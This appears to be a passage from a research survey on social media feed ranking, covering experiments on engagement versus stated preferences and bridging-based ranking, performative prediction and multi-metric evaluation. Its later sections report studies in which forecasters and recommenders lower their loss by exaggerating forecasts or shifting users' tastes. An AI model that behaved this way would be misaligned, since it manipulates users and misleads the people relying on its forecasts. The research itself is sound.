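Platforms can also ask users what they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. To measure revealed preferences, they gave participants one minute to scroll through eight posts and interact with them as they normally would. To measure stated preferences, they showed participants eight different posts from the same categories and asked them to divide 10 coins among the posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed.

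Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. In interviews, they then used 15 posts to arrange a feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did, and placed more trustworthy sources near the top.

The study cannot show how common such gaps are, because the team excluded people without one. Its engagement ranking was also much cruder than a personalised feed, because it used each post's overall popularity.

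The larger objection is that stated preferences are also a proxy. People may give answers that sound respectable, and someone arranging a feed for an imaginary person may be describing what others ought to read. Two participants wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but knew too little about the news sources to tell which were reliable, and ended up with feeds much like the engagement ranking. Others pointed out that many users have no strong preferences, or want different things on different days. Kim and colleagues accept that true preferences may be impossible to establish, but argue that answers given after reflection come closer to them than quick reactions do.

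That argument is most convincing when people regret what they clicked on. It is weaker for a song or a joke, where the immediate reaction may be most of the value. Surveying users also works only on a small scale, since nobody will rate every post they see. A platform that wants to rank by stated preferences therefore has to train a model on the survey answers it has and predict the rest. Some posts will then reach the top of the feed because the model overestimated how favourably users would rate them.

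## Measured effects of engagement ranking and of its alternatives

Since 2022, several research teams have used browser extensions to record or rearrange the social media feeds of consenting users. They measured how far engagement ranking departs from what users say they want, and tested other rankings on real feeds. Most of the effects they found are small.

Studies of ranking systems usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which express a change relative to how much a measure typically varies. If a measure follows a normal distribution, a rise of 0.5 SD moves an average case from the 50th percentile to the 69th, while a rise of 0.03 SD moves it only to the 51st.

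### Angrier tweets that users barely preferred

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm with 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the recent ones.

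| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The tweets the algorithm selected were also 0.24 SD more partisan and expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about those opponents afterwards. They also felt 0.12 SD happier, as well as angrier. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, rather than users, rate the tweets.

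Twitter's own experiments showed that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did. But users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and for political tweets they preferred the latest ones.

A later study of X found a similar gap using broader values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts each user followed. The values common in these posts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the user's priorities, but the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post had a correlation of −0.15.

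Replies may explain part of the gap. Users tended to like and repost content that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave them a high weight. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. In their replication, the overall correlation was slightly positive for Republicans but remained negative for Democrats.

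### Low-quality news with and without an algorithm

Engagement may favour worse information even without an algorithm. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed almost 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They scored each site's quality by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

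A person's posts linking to the lowest-quality sites received about 7% more likes and shares than the same person's posts linking to the highest-quality sites. Because the comparison was between posts by the same person, differences in follower numbers or writing skill between people cannot explain the result. Lower-quality links did better on all seven platforms studied. The relationship was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms cannot be the whole explanation.

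Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users may prefer novel, negative or moralising content. If so, a platform that ranks by predicted engagement will tend to favour lower-quality sources even if its developers don't intend it to. X may have limited this effect, because the link between quality and views there was only a fifth as strong as the link between quality and engagement.

High-quality news still received far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it. The 7% difference came more from low engagement with popular outlets, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually high engagement with the worst sites. Site quality is itself a proxy for an article's accuracy, since good outlets make mistakes and poor ones publish true stories.

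### Hiding toxic posts

If hostile content attracts engagement, removing it should reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán, McCrosky and Stalinski tested this on 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over six weeks in the summer of 2022. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension hid every post or comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the four describes the results in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

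An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. The drop was largest on Facebook, where users spent about 9% less time each day and saw and clicked on fewer ads. They spent some of that time on other platforms instead, such as Reddit, so a company that hides toxic posts may lose some business to its competitors.

Lower engagement does not necessarily mean that users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. Participants also said how much money they would want for reading similar posts again. Some toxic posts raised the amount they asked for, so people clicked more on something they found less pleasant. But the effect on this amount was mixed, so the experiment does not show that every toxic post makes users worse off.

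### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used users' survey answers to simulate a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the roughly 20 they had collected for that user, breaking ties at random.

The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A feed that satisfies its user better can therefore also give a more one-sided picture of politics.

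A small change mostly avoided this side effect. When tweets had the same score, the team chose those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. A real platform could also choose from thousands of posts instead of 20, so it might find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome. But it would have to predict each person's answers, while the simulation used their actual ones.

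According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies already train models on survey questions about individual posts and use their predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve user retention. But engagement still dominates the companies' rankings.

Users can also state their preferences in general terms. In Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, people chose which of the 19 basic values they wanted more or less of, and a language model helped reorder their X feeds to match. Across 188 feeds, the new order had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with X's own, so two posts would appear in the same order in both feeds only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the two feeds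 apart, though this became harder as they adjusted more values. These experiments tested recognition, so they show that the controls work but not that they make users better off.

People's stated preferences also depend on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described their ideal Bluesky feed in writing. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they had left out, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description and 23% were neutral. Participants who revised their descriptions without an interviewer split about evenly between the feeds built from their first and revised descriptions. The study did not compare any of these feeds with one ranked by engagement.

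### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of, or posts with qualities that might help them get along. It played a large part in the biggest independent test of alternative rankings so far. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Of the 9,386 participants, a control group kept the platforms' own rankings and the rest each received one of five alternatives.

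| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moves up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging with less toxicity | Also moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
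| Diverse approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserts news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

The index measured *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It fell by 0.027 SD across all five rankings. On a 100-point warmth scale, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

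The effect is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, and the team tested ten main outcomes, so one of them might easily have passed the 5% significance threshold by chance. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They changed the position of posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, and found an effect of about 2.1 points on the same scale.

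The new rankings had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even the ranking that added news did not improve participants' scores on a quiz about which headlines were true. Each survey's quiz had only five headlines, so it could have missed a small improvement.

Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X means that its existing ranking did not maximise time spent, and that a ranking designed for another purpose could raise it. Engagement and other aims can still conflict. A platform with a poor ranking can improve both, but once it has made all such improvements, it can increase one only by reducing the other. The losses on Facebook and Reddit would be expected if those platforms were closer to that point.

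Each participant's feeds changed on all three platforms together, so the experiment cannot show that the changes to X's feed alone reduced polarisation and increased time on X. The result also depended on the ranking, since ranking by diverse approval reduced time on X. Time is only a proxy for revenue, which the team did not measure.

An index of users' experiences fell by 0.038 SD. It combined questions about whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen content that was bad for the world. The fall came mainly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and unexpected opinions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones users valued. The bridging ranking with less toxicity reduced polarisation without a significant fall in this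 index, so it has the best overall results of the five rankings.

These rankings also relied on proxies. The team dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments. They did not systematically validate the language model's predictions of what both parties would value. The diverse approval ranking had no significant effect, which may be because bridging content has little influence or because the model did not identify it well.

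### Effects on what users believe

Polarisation measures feelings, which are neither accurate nor inaccurate. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen measured accuracy directly in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026). They first had 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts about six topics, including some forecasts about society. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs about the topics, read a feed of three posts on them and stated their beliefs again. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* lists the five ways of choosing the posts:

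- at random;
- by total engagement;
- by approval from the reader's own political side, which the researchers call personalised engagement;
- by approval from both sides, which is bridging-based ranking;
- by how much a post should improve the group's accuracy, which they call intelligence-based ranking.

Personalised engagement ranking left participants with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method, yet they rated its posts as more insightful. A platform that chose between feeds by asking users how informative each one was would have picked the one that misled them most. Users' ratings can therefore fail as a proxy for accuracy, as clicks can.

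Intelligence-based ranking produced more accurate judgments than random or engagement-based ranking, and bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. The abstract calls this only "partial support" for the two methods. The experiment was also artificial, because participants saw three posts instead of a feed, and approval from one's own political side is a much cruder signal than a platform's prediction of what an individual will do. Outside an experiment, a platform rarely knows which posts will make people's judgments more accurate, so intelligence-based ranking would need another proxy.

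William Brady and colleagues studied users' beliefs about what other people consider acceptable in political discussion. According to Northwestern University (2026), they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky during the 2024 election. Bluesky allows outsiders to build feeds, so the team could control the whole algorithm. For eight weeks, each participant used a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less weight to extreme political users.

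In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement feed contained 13–17% more toxic content than the chronological one. Its users judged other people's standards less accurately, by about 5 points on the survey's scale. Unexpectedly, they underestimated their peers' tolerance of toxic political posts. The diversified feed made these judgments more accurate but did not significantly reduce animosity between the parties.

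After the election, the engagement feed reduced users' overall enjoyment of Bluesky, while the diversified feed maintained or improved it. But participants found the individual posts in the diversified feed slightly less enjoyable. A platform that relies on ratings of individual posts may therefore misjudge how much people enjoy the feed as a whole.

### Experiments that found no effect on polarisation

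The best-known evidence that ranking has no large effect on polarisation or political attitudes comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. In other experiments they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on either. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement.

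Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer one reason why removing an algorithm may have no effect. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch feeds, while others stayed with the one they already used.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 SD and made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political opinions. The researchers found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the algorithm off. If something similar had happened on Facebook, the Meta experiments would not have detected it, because their participants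 had already been using Facebook's algorithm.

This explanation has limits. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed even though X's default was the algorithmic one, so they may differ from most users. A change in opinion also does not show that people's beliefs became less accurate. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change affective polarisation, so such a lasting effect cannot explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on it.

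Sample size may explain more. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 3,759 participants began with the algorithmic feed. Splitting that many people into two equal groups typically makes the groups' averages differ by about 0.03 SD through chance alone, before any statistical adjustment. That is as large as the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The null results are therefore good evidence against a large short-term effect on polarisation, but compatible with a very small one.

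The interventions also differed. A chronological feed removes all ranking, along with any benefits it had, and leaves hostile posts from followed accounts in place, whereas the rankings that reduced polarisation acted on particular kinds of content.

### Phones, short exposure and creators

Browser extensions can change what people see on a computer, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge only recruited people who said at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop. Even so, participants would have seen the platforms' usual rankings on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

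People who install a research extension may also differ from other users. In the Twitter audit, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparison between rankings is fair, but the results may not apply to people who left.

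There is less evidence about video apps. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with automated accounts and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Accounts that started with Democratic videos received a systematically different mix of partisan content from those that started with Republican videos. Automated accounts can record what TikTok recommends, but they have no preferences or beliefs to measure.

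Exposure was short in most of these studies. The Twitter audit recorded readers' reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may fade within hours. A six-month study gives users time to adjust to a new ranking, but it is too short for a platform's whole culture to change. Ranking also affects which accounts people follow, so even a chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm's earlier rankings. Comparing it with an algorithmic feed could therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

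The largest unknown is how creators would respond. These experiments changed the ranking for only a tiny share of each creator's audience, so creators had no reason to change what they posted. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, journalists and politicians might write more constructively to reach more people, so Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation. The toxicity experiment supports this somewhat, because users who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves. However, Brady and colleagues found no significant change in how much their participants engaged with toxic content. Creators could also learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more constructive. If the nuance classifier that mostly detected long comments had stayed in use platform-wide, the easiest way to reach more readers would have been to write longer comments.

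## Predictors that change what they predict

A weather forecast does not change the weather, so meteorologists can judge it by what happens next. Forecasts about people are different because people may act on them. If viewers come to like what a platform shows them, the platform's predictions help produce the data that later confirm them. A predictor can then improve its measured accuracy by describing people better or by making them more predictable, and the accuracy figure does not show which has happened.

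Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of a traffic jam can make the jam less likely if drivers avoid that road.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Suppose a developer deploys a model θ, and people's reactions to it produce data with the distribution D(θ). The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on those data:

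PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it produces itself. A model can therefore lower its performative risk by producing data that are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The model sees a sign X, which is +1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The real probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the sign's own effect and ε is the influence of the forecast. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), which makes the forecast equal to the real probability. A model's expected loss on its own data is

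¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the two models compare as follows when X is +1.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Real probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model exaggerates by 7.5 percentage points and still has the lower loss, because its bolder forecast pushes the coin further from 50–50.

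Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In this example, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and approaches the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere) and the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in general they can be far apart, and treats this as a reason to minimise performative risk directly. That makes sense for a firm whose goal is a low loss, but the stable model is better for anyone who wants a faithful forecast.

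### Honest forecasts and the Brier score

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the real probability then depends on p. If p is below 70%, most depositors stay calm and the real probability is 50%. If p is 70% or more, many rush to withdraw their money and the real probability is 90%. Forecasts of 50% and 90% are therefore both self-fulfilling. The expected Brier score of a self-fulfilling forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. A forecaster that minimises the expected score will announce 90%. Its forecasts will be perfectly calibrated and its expected score will be 64% lower than if it announced 50%, but a run will be much more likely.

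The expected Brier score of any forecast is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The usual proof that this score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster can't change the second term, so it fails once the forecast affects q. The best-scoring forecast in the newspaper example is honest, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this is unusual. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-fulfilling and a different forecast scores better. Under mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both self-fulfilling and optimal.

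Under the Brier score, if the real probability q changes smoothly with the forecast p, the slope of the expected score at an honest forecast is (1 − 2q)q′, where q′ is the rate at which q changes with p. This slope is zero only if q is one half or the forecast has no influence at that point. Otherwise, a slight exaggeration in the right direction improves the expected score, because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration.

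Oesterheld and colleagues give their own example of a bank run, in which the response is smooth and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling. Their formula gives these Brier scores.

| Announced chance of a run | Real chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring announcement is that a run is certain, which is false and also makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

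The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast p is wrong by at most s × |p − ½|, where s is the most the real probability can move per unit change in the forecast. If s is 0.2, the error is at most 10 percentage points. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses to the forecast, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10, where the largest possible distance is 1.41. These models are simplified, and nobody knows how strongly real outcomes would respond to an influential forecaster.

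Oesterheld and colleagues consider two remedies, the first of which is a different scoring rule. For two outcomes, they construct rules whose best-scoring forecasts are as close to honest as desired, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might predict badly near 50%. The rules also still reward choosing one self-fulfilling forecast over another. For three or more outcomes, the team proves that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

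The second remedy changes what the forecaster optimises. Training holds the real probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast, then updates them and repeats. If this process converges, it converges to a self-fulfilling forecast, and the starting point determines which one. In the smooth bank example, a forecaster that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The forecaster is then honest and has no incentive to cause a run, though it may still cause one by accident.

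Competition may help when people use forecasts to choose between actions. A lone forecaster can score better by steering people towards the action with the most predictable result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest between several forecasters, in which one can gain only at another's expense. A forecaster then gains no advantage by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict.

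An honest forecast can still be bad for the people it affects. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The 90% forecast of a bank run is an example.

### Recommenders that could shape their users

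A recommender has more influence than a newspaper forecast because it chooses what its users see. *Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes *learning*, or predicting existing data better, from *steering*, or changing people's behaviour so that they produce data the firm prefers. Most research on steering by recommenders consists of simulations.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm starts to influence the quantities it predicts. In their simplest test, a model predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation in the other at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and lowers the error at the next step by the other quantity's whole variance.

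Ordinary training did not exploit this opportunity, because it adjusted the model only to reduce the current error. The team then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Models that had made their later predictions easier were more likely to survive, so the false prediction often spread, even though the loss function had not changed. In a second test, a simpler algorithm meant to maximise only immediate rewards also learned to sacrifice them for later ones in three of five runs.

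Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users sooner. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that changing the training method can increase drift. Moving each model between separate copies of the environment was meant to stop it from benefiting from its own earlier influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

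*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes change with what they expect to see. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The study compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. It scored the items users chose against their tastes at that moment, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

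| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users got nothing of value as judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced engagement by 30%. It worked almost as well when the team trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past clicks, which is all a real platform would have. The penalty is a proxy too, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulated world in which manipulation increases engagement, and noted that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

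### Feedback between ranking and popularity

A ranking can also be self-confirming without any long-term planning. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a platform that ranks news items by popularity, where people are more likely to click on items near the top. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η. People like or share only items close to their own views, and people with extreme views do so more often. Extreme items therefore rise in the ranking, which brings them more clicks and makes them more popular still.

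Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. The proof assumes that an item's expected rank depends linearly on its expected popularity, an assumption their simulations support. When they raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the average distance between the truth and the news people clicked on rose from 2.4 to 3.6. But if moderates like and share as much as extremists, a higher η moves clicks towards the truth, because most people's views are close to it.

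They also looked for the effect in surveys of real people. In January 2018, Facebook gave shares and reactions more weight in its ranking. Afterwards, Italians who used the internet to form political opinions became about 5 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the political centre, relative to those who did not. In the United States, the equivalent increase for Facebook users, relative to users of other social media, was 4 to 7 points. A measure of hostility between Italian parties' supporters rose by 0.067, or about 0.12 SD. (The paper's text gives 0.9 SD, which does not match its own table.)

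This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people chose their own media and the Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. Italy also had an election in March 2018, though the results held when the team excluded the months before it. But a change for all users can have effects that experiments on a few thousand people miss. In Italy, the shift towards the extremes became clear only in the third month.

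### Whether real users become more predictable

There is good evidence that deployed recommenders influence people, but very little that they make people more predictable. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, found that X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Those follows give the algorithm new data about users, but the team did not test whether the data helped it predict them better.

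*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a feedback loop in a randomised experiment on a short-video platform. To discourage late-night use, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use remained higher for weeks after the promotion ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had learned from the responses that some users wanted more celebrity content, and kept supplying it. On this account, those users already had a taste for celebrity content, but higher use alone cannot rule out that the campaign created some of it.

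The largest recent experiment gives some evidence against narrowing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with the continually updated one, using 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title was 0.5% higher with the updated version. But users watched 1.2% more distinct titles, and a standard index of how concentrated viewing was fell by 1.2%. Concentration should have risen if better recommendations worked mainly by steering everyone towards the same hits.

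All the authors worked for Netflix, and the comparison covers the effect of two months of improvements, not of having a recommender. Variety is also different from predictability, since one person's viewing could become easier to predict while the audience as a whole spread out over more titles. The titles people played were slightly higher on their home pages with the updated version, but that would happen whether the recommender had learned their tastes better or steered their choices.

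To separate the two, a platform could randomly assign users to different recommenders for several months, then offer everyone the same randomly chosen items. It would train equally good predictors on equal amounts of data from each group. If the predictions were more accurate for one group, that group would have become more predictable. None of these experiments included such a test. Even with one, a result from existing users might not apply to future users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect both the people in a sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the population does the opposite.

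## Evaluating on several measures at once

A platform's accuracy can improve because its users have become more predictable, and a weather model's squared error can fall because its maps have become smoother. A single measure does not show whether it improved for a good reason, so evaluators often add a second one that would get worse if the first had improved for a bad reason.

Suppose two forecasters predict a quantity whose standard deviation is 1, and both sets of forecasts correlate at 0.7 with the outcomes. The cautious forecaster's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.7, and the bold forecaster's have a standard deviation of 1. The *variance ratio* is the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes, so a realistic forecaster has a ratio of 1.

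| Forecaster | MSE | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Bold | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The cautious forecaster has the lower MSE, while the bold one has the better variance ratio. The variance ratio cannot replace the MSE, because a forecaster who repeats the outcome of a random past day also has a ratio of 1, but an MSE of 2.

### Four ways to use a second measure

An evaluator with both numbers can use them in several ways:

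- A *scorecard* reports both numbers and leaves the choice to the reader.
- A *limit* excludes any forecaster below a minimum standard. If the variance ratio must be at least 0.8, only the bold forecaster qualifies.
- A *weighted sum* combines the measures into one score. If the penalty is the MSE plus λ times the distance of the variance ratio from 1, the bold forecaster wins once λ exceeds 0.18.
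- A *Pareto front* is the set of best trade-offs. It excludes a candidate only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Both forecasters are on the front, but one with an MSE of 0.73 and a variance ratio of 0.81 would not be, because the bold forecaster is better on both.

How measures are combined matters more when developers optimise the result. An optimiser can worsen anything its proxy omits. Setting a minimum level for a measure limits the decline, but doesn't reward performance above that minimum. A weighted sum lets a large gain on one measure offset a serious loss on another.

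A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three models score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two measures. All three are on the Pareto front. But for any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided models scores at least 5 and the balanced model scores 4. Requiring at least 3 on each measure would select the balanced model.

### Separate scores and a composite in weather forecasting

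WeatherBench 2 is a public benchmark for comparing learned and physics-based weather models. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, who developed it, argue in *WeatherBench 2* (2023) that no set of metrics can fully describe a good forecast, so they publish separate headline scores instead of a single leaderboard. ECMWF takes a similar approach and also collects feedback from its experts and users.

Separate scores give a clear result when one kind of model wins on all of them. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) uses five measures to compare models from the first WeatherBench, which relied mainly on root mean squared error. It concludes that the physics-based models of 2020 dominated the learned ones.

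Garg and colleagues instead scored their ten learned models with a weighted sum of six measures, each expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows each measure's weight multiplied by the gap between the best and worst models on that measure five days ahead.

| Part | Weight | Range across models | Largest effect on the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the wind's total energy | 0.20 | 0.012–0.921 | 0.182 |
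| Effective resolution | 0.15 | 0.050–1.000 | 0.143 |
| Match with the real power spectrum | 0.20 | 0.341–0.977 | 0.127 |
| Physical consistency | 0.15 | 0.472–0.667 | 0.029 |
| Time for errors to double | 0.15 | 0.687–0.774 | 0.013 |
| Skill in extreme weather | 0.15 | 0.625–0.655 | 0.005 |

FourCastNet 3 had the highest composite score, 0.820, and FengWu had the lowest, 0.382. The composite does not include root mean squared error for pressure patterns. AIFS, FengWu and FuXi had the lowest such error at most lead times but ranked seventh, tenth and ninth on the composite.

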